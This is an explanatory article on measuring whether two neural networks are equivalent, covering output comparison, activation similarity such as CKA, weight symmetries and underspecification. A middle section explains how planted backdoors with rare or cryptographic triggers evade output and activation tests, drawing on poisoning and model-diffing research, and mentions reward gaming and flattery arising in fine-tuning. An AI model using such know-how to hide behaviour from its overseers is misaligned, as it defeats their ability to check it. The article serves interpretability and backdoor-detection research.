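# Measuring whether two neural networks are the same: the limits of comparing behaviour and comparing weights

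## What is being compared when two neural networks are compared?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants. Engineers don't set these constants by hand but use a training procedure that adjusts them in small steps until the network's outputs on a collection of examples are good enough. No one writes down how the finished network does its job. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out by taking trained networks apart and describing the steps inside them. Much of this work involves determining whether two networks, or two parts of networks, perform the same computation. The answer depends on what researchers compare, and different choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair.

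### A network small enough to read

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, uses a network that computes the absolute value of a number. It has one input, x, and two neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a constant, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. Here the fixed function is ReLU (short for "rectified linear unit"), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. One neuron multiplies x by 1, the other multiplies it by −1, and the output adds up what the two neurons produce:

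y = 1·ReLU(1·x) + 1·ReLU(−1·x)

For x = 3 the neurons produce 3 and 0, so y is 3. For x = −2 they produce 0 and 2, so y is 2.

The four multipliers, (1, −1, 1, 1), are the network's weights. Most networks also have biases, constants that a neuron adds to its sum, and people usually count these among the weights. Weights do not change after training. The numbers that the neurons produce, (3, 0) for one input and (0, 2) for the other, are activations, and they change with the input. Neurons that receive the same inputs form a layer. Large networks stack dozens of layers, and each layer's activations are the next layer's inputs.

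A network that sorts its inputs into classes computes one score per class. Suppose the tiny network has to label numbers "far from zero" or "near zero", with y as the score for the first label and a constant 1 as the score for the second. For x = 3 the scores are 3 and 1, so the label is "far from zero". These raw scores are called logits. A standard formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities, here about 88 and 12 per cent. Language models also compute logits, one for every word or word fragment that could come next.

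### Weights, function and mechanism

The function of a network is the complete table of its inputs and outputs. Two networks are functionally equivalent if they give the same output on every possible input, which is a stronger condition than solving the same task. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained two-neuron ReLU networks on XOR, a task with only four inputs, in which the right answer is 1 when exactly one of two binary digits is 1. Different random starts led to six distinct solutions. All six solve the task, but they fall into two families that compute different functions, because they give different outputs on inputs other than those four.

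Conversely, many sets of weights can give the same function. Swapping the two neurons of the absolute-value network changes the weights to (−1, 1, 1, 1) but leaves the output the same for every x. Doubling the weight going into the first neuron and halving the weight coming out of it also leaves the output unchanged, because ReLU(2x)/2 equals ReLU(x). Such changes are called weight-space symmetries, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys them. According to *Interfaces and Modules* (2026), a plain layered network has at least as many function-preserving reorderings as the product of the factorials of its layer widths. That is 2 for the tiny network and 3,628,800 for a single layer of ten neurons. Rescaling adds infinitely many more symmetries. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes the space of all weight settings as divided into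 classes, each containing the settings that give one function. Such a class is also called a fibre.

Networks can also be compared by mechanism, the internal steps that turn an input into an output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define it as the organisation of activations, and of the transformations applied to them, that produces a given behaviour. Swapping two neurons changes the weights but not the steps. The steps can also differ while the function stays the same. For example, the absolute value of x also equals x + 2·ReLU(−x). A network with a direct connection from input to output could compute it that way, passing x along and adding a correction when x is negative. For x = −2, the sum is −2 + 4 = 2. For positive x, the correcting neuron contributes nothing and the output comes entirely from the direct connection, whereas in Olah's network it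 comes from a neuron.

Larger tasks leave more room for this. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) devised six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of them sort the list and check the result against the expected order. The other two count, because a list of ten numbers with no duplicates must contain every value if only ten values are possible. Sun and Toneva wrote each procedure directly into a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) and generated a hundred variants of each. All six hundred networks got at least 96 per cent of cases right, so accuracy does little to distinguish the networks that sort from those that count. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) points out more generally that infinitely many algorithms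 match any given one in their inputs and outputs, and therefore ranks functional equivalence as the weakest form of equivalence between algorithms.

There is no agreed standard for how different two sets of steps must be to count as two mechanisms. Sorting and counting are clearly different mechanisms, but a network that splits one neuron's work between two identical copies is a harder case. Most people would probably say that its mechanism is still the same.

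### Where interpretability needs the comparison

Researchers often train a simpler substitute for a layer that is too tangled to interpret, and study the substitute instead. One such substitute, a transcoder, is a small network trained to predict the layer's output from its input while keeping only a few of its units active at a time. Their findings apply to the original only if the two work in the same way, and Olah's note, which he calls very preliminary, shows how they may not. He trained a transcoder to imitate a function that takes the absolute value of each number in a list. One particular list made up 5 per cent of the training examples, and the transcoder developed a unit devoted to it. The original function treats that list like any other, so a researcher who trusted the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the original had memorised it.

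A small network can also stand in for a large one, which takes more resources to interpret. Sun and Toneva point out that analysing the small model is enough if it demonstrably shares the large one's interpretation. They tested this on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". By their measure, two models from the open Pythia family, with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters, solve this task in the same way.

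Researchers can also compare a network with earlier versions of itself, using copies saved during training, known as checkpoints. Differences between checkpoints show when an ability appeared and what else changed at the same time. Barez and colleagues give the example of induction heads, components that continue a repeated sequence by looking up what followed last time. In the models studied, these form between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens (word fragments) of training text, and the models' ability to learn from their prompt improves sharply over the same period. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) tracked circuits, the sets of connected components that carry out a given task, and found that their size can fluctuate considerably while the algorithm stays the same. Comparing only the components could therefore show a difference between checkpoints that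 use the same algorithm.

Training starts from random weights, so two runs of the same recipe end in different places. This raises the question of what a finding about one network says about its siblings, which Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, treats as a basic problem for the field. Suppose a researcher reports that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of some language model keep track of noun phrases. (Attention heads are the parts that move information between positions in a text.) The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect those same numbers in the next run. In a companion post, *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott lists five respects in which two circuits might still correspond:

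- what they do, for example whether disabling them has similar effects
- when in training they appear
- which layer they sit in
- how they connect to other parts
- where they lie in the space of weights

Trott then looked at attention heads that attend to the preceding token, in four sizes of Pythia model with nine random starts each. Among models of the same size, these heads emerged at very similar points in training. This is encouraging, but they are among the simplest attention heads. Trott also identified them only by where they attend and did not test what effect they have.

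The comparison most directly relevant to safety is between a model before and after fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. Barez and colleagues note that many worrying behaviours, such as flattering the user or gaming the reward, arise at this stage. Fine-tuning can also plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. "Model diffing" looks for internal features or circuits that differ between the two models. Its tools produce false alarms because fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a feature in the activations, and the usual methods, which break activations down into a dictionary of features, cannot yet distinguish a rotated feature from a new one.

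### Four things one can compare

Most similarity scores start from two lists of numbers, and the commonest way to compare two lists is cosine similarity. Multiply the lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both lists, where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and both lengths are 5, so the score is 24/25 = 0.96. Overall size makes no difference, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) score 1. Lists at right angles, such as (3, 4) and (−4, 3), score 0, and opposites score −1. Longer lists work the same way, with more products to add.

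One way to compare two networks is to run both on the same sample of inputs and compare their logits, their probabilities or just their chosen labels. The result is a measure of behavioural similarity. Outputs are convenient to compare because, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) observe in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, they have a fixed meaning, so the score for "rabbit" in one classifier corresponds to the score for "rabbit" in the other. But matching outputs don't show whether the networks computed them in the same way. In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues start from two large vision models that both label an image "rabbit", and ask how much of the computation leading to that label the models share.

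The lists may instead hold activations, which gives a representational similarity. The neurons of one network have no predetermined match in the other. For x = 3, the absolute-value network has activations (3, 0) and its swapped twin has (0, 3), with a cosine of 0. Anyone who compares activations must therefore first choose which differences to ignore, such as the order of the neurons or a rotation of the whole set. Klabunde and colleagues stress that similar outputs can come from dissimilar activations, and the reverse.

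A third option is to compare the weights directly, without using any data. Matrix similarity is the cosine between the two networks' weights, with each network's weights written out as one long list.

Interpretability researchers mostly want to compare the networks' algorithms. This requires first extracting a description of each algorithm, because an algorithm is not a list of numbers, and Sun and Toneva remark that the field has no precise notion of what makes such a description valid. Their method avoids the description. It generates many variants of each network that should share its algorithm, then checks whether the two groups can be told apart by their activations alone. In practice, even a conclusion about algorithms may therefore rest on activations from a sample of inputs.

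### The two-part complaint

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (May 2026), object to the existing measures on two grounds. Measures of behaviour miss mechanisms that operate only out of distribution, on inputs outside the range from which the test data come. Measures of parameters depend on the basis, the set of directions along which the coordinates are written (one per neuron, for example), and so they disregard weight-space symmetries. Both faults show up even in the small absolute-value network, which is compared below with its swapped twin and with a network that returns x.

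| Network | Weights | Function | Cosine of outputs with the original, for x = 1, 2, 3 | Cosine of weights with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, −1, 1, 1) | absolute value of x | 1 | 1 |
| Swapped twin | (−1, 1, 1, 1) | absolute value of x | 1 | 0 |
| Impostor | (1, −1, 1, −1) | x | 1 | 0.5 |

The impostor and the original give the same outputs on positive inputs, so testing only those inputs cannot distinguish them, although they disagree on every negative number. Comparing weights does distinguish them, but it places the impostor closer to the original than the twin is, even though the twin computes exactly the same function as the original. Backdoors are a serious case of the first problem, because whoever plants one intends that ordinary test data will never trigger it.

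Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues think matrix similarity might work along a single training run, where an update does not arbitrarily reshuffle the neurons, but expect it to fail between networks trained separately. They see comparing activations as a tempting compromise between comparing behaviour and comparing weights, but one that has the problems of both. They propose three criteria for a good measure and a score meant to meet them, tensor similarity, which works only for networks of a special kind. Although they write about mechanisms throughout, they define equivalence by function, so two models are equivalent when their outputs agree on every input, up to a positive constant factor. By that standard, the two ways of computing an absolute value, with a neuron for each sign or with a correction for negative numbers, are the same.

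## Why can comparing outputs miss a mechanism that the test data do not trigger?

A single negative test input would have shown that the two networks in the absolute-value example differ. Choosing that input is easy for a network with one input and two neurons. The right test inputs are not obvious for a language model, because nobody knows in advance where two models might differ, and any test set covers a tiny part of what users could type.

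### An average over inputs

Anyone who measures behavioural similarity needs a source of test inputs. Statisticians describe such a source by a distribution, here called D, which gives the probability of drawing each possible input. In practice D is whatever process produced the test set, such as collecting photographs from the web. Most behavioural similarity scores are averages over D of some comparison s between the outputs of two networks, f and g:

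S(f, g) = E[ s(f(x), g(x)) ], with x drawn from D

E stands for the average. The simplest choice of s is 1 if both networks pick the same label and 0 if they don't, which makes S the agreement rate. In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues use the complement, the disagreement rate, and warn that its range depends on how accurate the networks are. If two classifiers each get 1 per cent of cases wrong, they can disagree on at most 2 per cent, so their agreement rate is at least 98 per cent however differently they work.

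Comparing probabilities is more sensitive than comparing labels. Suppose one network gives two labels probabilities of 88 and 12 per cent, and another gives them 60 and 40. Both pick the first label, so they agree. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does register the difference. For each label, it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, weights it by the first network's probability, and adds up the results:

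0.88 · ln(0.88/0.60) + 0.12 · ln(0.12/0.40) ≈ 0.19

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0 when two networks give identical probabilities. Its value depends on which network comes first, so some researchers prefer the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant that compares each network's probabilities with the average of the two sets.

The cosine similarity of outputs also has a version for distributions:

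cos(f, g) = E[f(x)·g(x)] / √( E[‖f(x)‖²] · E[‖g(x)‖²] )

Here f(x)·g(x) is the same sum of products as in the cosine of two lists. The score is a ratio built from three averages, and an input with probability zero under D adds nothing to these averages or to those in the other measures. If f and g give the same outputs on every input that D can produce, the agreement rate is 1, the KL divergence is 0 and the cosine is 1 (provided the outputs are not all zero), whatever f and g output on other inputs. Klabunde and colleagues warn that a high score on one set of inputs may only mean that those inputs were easy, and that inputs from outside the usual range tend to amplify differences.

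### A trigger in one input out of a million

The weakness remains when D does produce the relevant inputs, as long as it produces them rarely. Take two networks that are identical except on a fraction p of inputs, those containing some trigger. Suppose that all outputs have the same length r, and that on triggered inputs the two networks' outputs are unrelated, so that their products average out to zero. The ordinary inputs contribute (1 − p)·r² to the top of the cosine formula and the triggered ones contribute nothing. The bottom is r². This gives

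cos(f, g) = 1 − p

If one input in a million contains the trigger, the cosine is 0.999999. It would still be 0.999998 if the two networks gave exactly opposite outputs on the triggered inputs. These figures assume outputs of equal length, and a network whose outputs became a thousand times larger on triggered inputs would lower the cosine to about 0.71. But changing a label does not take unusually large outputs, and someone planting a backdoor has good reason to avoid them.

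These are exact averages over D, which nobody can compute for a realistic network. Researchers estimate them from a sample, and the sample may not contain the trigger at all. With 100,000 test inputs, the probability that at least one contains it is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 0.095

or about 9.5 per cent. In the remaining 90.5 per cent of cases, the measured cosine is exactly 1.

A test that shows no difference still limits how common a difference can be. If the networks differed on a fraction q of inputs, a sample of n inputs would show no difference with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5 per cent when q is about 3/n, so a test with no differences gives 95 per cent confidence that q is no larger than about 3/n. For 100,000 inputs the limit is 3 in 100,000, which is thirty times the frequency of the trigger in this example.

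| Test inputs | Chance that the sample contains the one-in-a-million trigger | Upper limit on the frequency of differences if the test finds none (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3 in 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 3 in 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 3 in 1,000,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 95% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Larger samples therefore help with rare triggers, though they require more testing. They do not help if the trigger has probability zero under D. In that case, the limit in the last column is still correct, since the networks differ on fewer than 3 in 100,000 inputs drawn from D, but we cannot use it to predict what happens when someone supplies the trigger on purpose.

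*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a loan classifier from an outside company. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy on a held-out set of past applications, but this will not reveal how it treats kinds of application that are rare in the data. A dishonest supplier could exploit those rare kinds.

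### Differences that nobody planted

Around 2019 and 2020, researchers tested whether networks trained in the same way on the same data, without sabotage, also behave alike outside the test data. The networks they used are old and small by today's standards.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned a hundred models from the same copy of BERT, an early language model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small added classifier. On the standard test set, all hundred models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and pairs of models agreed on an average of 93.1 per cent of examples.

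McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a diagnostic set designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. This gives the wrong answer when subject and object are swapped, because "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On these examples, the hundred models scored between 0.0 and 66.2 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The variation was concentrated in one of the six main categories of HANS, where word overlap points to the wrong answer and scores ranged from 5 to 55 per cent. Scores in the other five categories were reasonably consistent. A broader test with few examples of this kind could easily have missed this variation too.

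The scores alone do not show that the models worked differently inside. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the models that did relatively well on the word-overlap examples as using syntactic features, and the rest as relying on something close to a "bag of words", which ignores word order. If that is right, the models used two different mechanisms despite an agreement rate of 93 per cent.

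D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different networks that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Arbitrary details, such as the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training), then determine which of these networks it returns.

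D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a more familiar failure, in which the training data contain a misleading pattern that every good solution has to use. For example, some skin-cancer classifiers rely on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. If that were the whole problem, identically trained networks should all fail in the same way, so the researchers looked for variation between networks as well as a fall in the average score.

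In one experiment, researchers trained fifty image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the classifiers averaged 75.9 per cent correct, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A network's score on the ordinary photographs had little relation to its score on the pixelated ones.

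Pairs of these classifiers disagreed on 16 per cent of ImageNet photographs and on 51 per cent of those in ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual settings. The increase is smaller when the classes are matched, because ObjectNet covers only some of the ImageNet classes and the classifiers already disagreed on 24.5 per cent of ordinary photographs of those classes. Low accuracy also leaves more room for disagreement, and the classifiers got only about 26 per cent of ObjectNet right. The spread in their ObjectNet accuracy was only about twice the spread on the standard test.

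D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random start of the fine-tuning. For two of the networks, confidence matched accuracy in nearly the same way on all four types of camera in the training data, but the two differed markedly on a fifth type that the training data did not include.

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds. The training text consisted of statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, and never gave a city's coordinates. The final training losses of all 278 models fell within a band of 5 per cent.

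Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model on a new task, computing the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In the fine-tuning examples, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. On new examples of this kind, the median model got 89 per cent right. On examples that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 per cent. The two scores were only moderately correlated (0.51), and many models that did well on the familiar examples did badly on the mixed ones.

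They also tried to transfer the ability by training poor models to imitate a good model's outputs on ordinary text. For two poor models, the KL divergence from the good model fell from 0.06 to 0.03 and from 0.10 to 0.02, and agreement on the most likely next token rose from 81 per cent to 83 or 84 per cent. Yet after fine-tuning, accuracy on the mixed examples stayed at about 7 per cent. Moving the poor models' internal activations closer to the good model's raised it to 28 and 27 per cent. Imitation had therefore made the outputs on ordinary text more alike without giving the poor models whatever made the good one generalise. In this case the models differed in how they would respond to further training, which a comparison of their current outputs isn't designed to measure.

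Most of this evidence comes from an artificial world and very small models, but Yang and Park also found differences between seeds when they fine-tuned two Pythia models. On questions that required combining two separately learned facts, accuracy ranged from 21 to 32 per cent across ten runs of the 160-million-parameter model, and from 30 to 54 per cent for the 410-million-parameter model. Whether the same holds for models of today's size is unknown.

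*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared fifty training runs of Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters and found that training mostly went the same way regardless of the seed, apart from some outlier runs. This is compatible with the other findings, since McCoy's hundred models also behaved very consistently except on unusual sentences.

In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured the average KL divergence between language models trained from different seeds. They found that the models converge faster and more reliably on frequent tokens than on infrequent ones. An average over ordinary text gives frequent tokens the most weight, so it mainly reflects the cases where models are most likely to agree.

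### Differences that somebody hides

Unlike differences caused by a random seed, an attacker's changes to a model can be designed to evade testing. Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can alter a model so that no efficient procedure that only queries the altered and original models can find an input on which they differ. Comparing outputs therefore fails to detect such changes even if the tester can choose the inputs freely and has the original model to compare with.

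That result does not cover every backdoor. Many attackers would work by poisoning, which means slipping doctored examples into the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a trigger condition planted this way cannot be both easy for the attacker to install and practically impossible for a defender to reconstruct. This holds if the condition enters training only through the labels of the poisoned examples, and if the defender has the model's weights and as many examples as the attacker used, and knows which of them set off the backdoor.

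To install the backdoor, the attacker needs a training procedure that learns the trigger condition from labelled examples, so that the model reacts to new triggers and ignores other inputs. A defender with equally many examples can run the same procedure to get a model that recognises the triggers about as well. If the condition is too hard to learn from examples, both the attacker and the defender fail.

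Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With a learnable condition and 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models separated new triggers from other inputs with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85 to 93 per cent. With a condition that models cannot learn through this kind of training, both stayed at about chance level, 50 per cent. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples but did not respond correctly to new ones. Three poisoning attacks from earlier research showed the same balance between attacker and defender.

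The weakness is that the defender needs examples representative of the trigger condition, which access to the weights does not automatically provide. Kaneko also tried an existing method that works backwards from a model to guess its triggers, testing it on conditions that required a set of fixed strings to appear together. For one or two strings, the method's examples were as good as correctly labelled ones. For three to eight strings, the defender generally needed more examples, and for ten strings, most attempts did not succeed within 10,000 examples.

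This limits how much Kaneko's theorem can help in comparing two networks. Someone who has representative examples of a trigger can already show that the networks differ by comparing their outputs on those examples. The theorem makes it easier to characterise a backdoor after finding instances of it, but does not provide a way to find the first instance. Kaneko explicitly separates reconstructing a trigger condition from detecting that a backdoor exists. The theorem also does not cover backdoors installed through means other than labels, including those of Goldwasser and colleagues.

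### Would better testing be enough?

One remedy is to draw the test inputs from a wider distribution. D'Amour and colleagues recommend "stress tests", in which one scores subgroups of the data separately, uses data that differ from the training data in a known way, or changes single inputs and checks that the output responds as it should. Separate scores are important because an average can hide disagreement on rare cases. If examples like those in HANS made up 1 per cent of a mixed test, two networks could disagree on every one of them and still agree on 99 per cent of the whole test.

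Stress tests find real differences, but mostly those that somebody had reason to suspect, because nobody writes a test for a shortcut or trigger they haven't thought of. The designers of HANS, for example, wrote its examples to expose three shortcuts that they thought models would learn.

Random noise can also miss a mechanism, even though it seems to avoid this dependence on human imagination. Suppose that each number in the input is drawn independently from a standard bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). Every region of the input space then has some probability of being sampled, but in high dimensions that probability can be tiny. Each number exceeds 1 about 16 per cent of the time. If a mechanism becomes active only when a particular hundred of these numbers all exceed 1, a random input has about a 1 in 10⁸⁰ chance of activating it, so no feasible sample will include such an input. Nissen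 Gonzalez and colleagues, who include outputs on Gaussian noise among the measures they test, argue that any finite set of probes can miss a reorganisation inside the network.

A tester can also search for inputs on which the networks disagree. The aim is then to find the largest difference rather than the average one, so how rarely a trigger occurs no longer matters. Klabunde and colleagues describe related scores based on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a network go wrong. One of these scores, ModelDiff, creates such changes for one network, applies them to the inputs of both, and compares how much each network's outputs change.

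If a search succeeds, it settles the matter, since one input with different outputs proves that the networks are not functionally equivalent. A failed search is much harder to interpret. Most searches follow the gradient, meaning that they calculate which small change to the input would increase the disagreement fastest. The absolute-value network shows how this can go wrong. Add a third neuron, so that the output becomes

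y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1000)

For every x up to 1000, the new neuron contributes nothing, so the output is the same as before. A search that starts at x = 5 finds no disagreement and no direction in which disagreement grows, so nothing directs it towards 1000. Someone who reads the weights of this small network will notice the new neuron at once, but there is no comparable way to spot one in a network with billions of weights. Where the result of Goldwasser and colleagues applies, no efficient search can find the difference using queries alone. Guaranteeing that two networks agree would require covering all possible inputs, and the amount of computation this takes is a separate problem.

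The third reply is that differences on inputs that never occur do not matter. This is reasonable for some purposes. A company that replaces a classifier with a cheaper copy mainly wants its customers to get the same answers, and a test on a random sample of real requests measures how often they do. The limit of 3 in 100,000 is then a meaningful guarantee, although it still allows 300 different answers a day for a service with ten million daily requests.

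The guarantee holds only while requests come from the same distribution. That distribution may change if a hospital buys a new type of camera, as in the retina experiment. An attacker who knows the trigger can send it as often as they like, so its frequency in past data does not predict its future frequency. Interpretability researchers also usually want to claim more than that two networks have given the same answers so far. If two networks share a mechanism, studying the first should help predict what the second will do with an unfamiliar input. McCoy's hundred models looked nearly interchangeable on the standard test, but someone who used findings from one to predict another's behaviour could have been badly wrong about sentences in which only the word order had changed.

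## Does comparing internal activations remove the problem?

Activations can hold information that does not show up in the outputs. In Yang and Park's experiment, training the poor models to imitate a good model's outputs hardly helped them, but moving their activations closer to the good model's did help. Comparing activations might therefore detect differences between networks that give the same answers.

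To measure representational similarity, researchers run both networks on the same inputs and record the activations of one layer in each. This gives two tables, each with one row per input and one column per neuron. The tables can have different numbers of columns, so the method also works for networks of different widths.

### Centred kernel alignment

The usual way to compare the two tables is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for this purpose. The first step is to subtract each column's average from its entries. If X and Y are the resulting tables, then

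CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Each entry of YᵀX compares one neuron from each network by multiplying their columns entry by entry and adding up the products. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. Comparing inputs instead of neurons gives the same score. Each network has a table of how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs, and CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables. It lies between 0 and 1.

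As an example, take the absolute-value network and the version that computes x + 2·ReLU(−x) with a direct connection and a single neuron. For the inputs −3, 0 and 3, the original's two neurons produce (0, 3), (0, 0) and (3, 0). Both columns average 1, so the rows of X are (−1, 2), (−1, −1) and (2, −1). The other network's neuron produces 3, 0 and 0, which gives Y the entries 2, −1 and −1. Then

YᵀX = (−3, 6), so ‖YᵀX‖² = 9 + 36 = 45

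‖XᵀX‖ = √(6² + 3² + 3² + 6²) ≈ 9.49 and ‖YᵀY‖ = 6

CKA ≈ 45 / (9.49 · 6) ≈ 0.79

The same calculation for other variants of the network gives these scores:

| Network compared with the original | Same function as the original? | CKA for x = −3, 0, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons swapped | yes | 1 |
| First neuron's input weight doubled, output weight halved | yes | 0.91 |
| Direct connection with one correcting neuron | yes | 0.79 |
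| Impostor, which returns x | no | 1 |
| Extra neuron ReLU(x − 1000) | no | 1 |

CKA handles the swapped neurons correctly because reordering, rotating or reflecting the activations doesn't change the score, and neither does rescaling them all by the same factor. Rescaling a single neuron does change the score, even when the next layer compensates for it exactly, so the second network scores only 0.91.

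Kornblith and colleagues chose this deliberately. They considered a score that ignores all invertible linear transformations, including every rotation and every rescaling of individual neurons. But they proved that such a score cannot distinguish between any two tables whose rows are linearly independent, which is possible whenever a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. The score would also ignore the relative size of the activations along different directions, which tends to be similar in networks trained from different random starts.

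Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) does ignore these transformations, because it looks for the weighted combinations of neurons in each network that correlate most strongly with each other. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, builds a table of similarities between inputs for each network and compares the two tables, often by rank order. Alex Williams points out in *Mind over metrics*, published in The Transmitter, that RSA and CKA become equivalent once RSA includes the centring step. A third approach, which Sun and Toneva's Congruity score relies on, uses linear regression to predict one network's activations from the other's.

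Small samples can inflate CKA. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that CKA approaches 1 even for random, unrelated activations when there are far more neurons than inputs. A debiased version corrects this. The error matters in practice. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) points to a method for detecting copied language models that computes CKA from only 200 inputs.

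### The score still depends on the inputs

The last network in the table scores 1 because its extra neuron produces 0 for all three inputs, and a column of zeros adds nothing to the sums. It would also score 1 on any other sample in which every x is 1000 or less. Comparing activations, like comparing outputs, therefore misses a mechanism that the sample never triggers.

Including a triggering input does not always help either. If we add x = 2000 to the sample, the two networks give different outputs, 2000 and 3000, but CKA stays above 0.9999. The large input dominates both tables, and the extra neuron responds to it in almost the same pattern as the first neuron.

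The influence of a direction on CKA grows with the fourth power of the spread of the activations along it. Suppose a layer's activations vary along two independent directions, with ten times as much spread along the first as along the second. Deleting the second direction lowers CKA only to about 0.99995. Removing a mechanism that uses a direction with little spread can therefore leave CKA almost unchanged.

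The similarity score depends on the inputs, so a ranking of models by similarity may also change from one dataset to another. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) finds that how well these similarities carry over between datasets depends mainly on what the models were trained to do, and less on their architecture or size.

### Same activations, different function

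Comparing hidden activations would not distinguish the impostor from the original, even with a perfect sample of inputs. The two networks have the same input weights, so their hidden neurons produce the same activations for every x. Only their output weights differ. Comparing the outputs as well would reveal the difference, because what a network computes also depends on its output weights.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far function and representation can vary independently in two-layer linear networks. Such a network multiplies its input by a matrix W₁ to get the hidden activations, then multiplies these by W₂ to get the output. For any invertible matrix Q,

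(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁

The output stays the same for every input, but the hidden activations change from W₁x to QW₁x. If the training data leave some input directions unused or irrelevant, even more solutions are possible. For a task that involved placing items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues picked a solution whose hidden activations formed the shape of an elephant.

They then asked what might force networks that compute the same function to have similar representations. Low error on new data does not, since networks with the lowest possible error on a second dataset can still have nearly arbitrary representations. Robustness to input noise does not either. Such noise adds error proportional to ‖W₂W₁‖², which depends only on the function, so every way of dividing that function between the two layers is equally robust.

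Noise in the weights, by contrast, adds an error that depends on ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², where X holds the training inputs. This sum changes with how the computation is split between the two layers. For example, a network with one hidden neuron can compute y = 4x with the weights 1 and 4, or with 2 and 2. For an input of 1, small independent errors in the weights cause an expected squared error proportional to 1 + 16 = 17 with the first pair and 4 + 4 = 8 with the second. In larger networks, minimising this error fixes the hidden activations on the training data up to rotation and reflection, which CKA ignores.

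Much of this carries over to ReLU networks. Braun and colleagues trained one with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then changed its weights until the activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted labels stayed the same across the whole training set. In other experiments, they used only changes that preserve the function exactly, such as adding neurons with no outgoing connections. They could still make the similarities between the activations for different inputs unrelated to the task.

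Braun and colleagues note that gradient descent tends to favour some solutions over others, possibly including those with small weights, whose representations do reflect the task. Ordinary training therefore won't necessarily produce representations unrelated to the task, and how closely representational similarity follows function in trained networks is an empirical question.

### Testing the scores against function

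The best-known test comes from Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021). They argued that a good score should be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do, and not to other changes. They compared CKA with a weighted form of CCA and with the orthogonal Procrustes distance, which is the distance that remains after rotating one table of activations to match the other as closely as possible.

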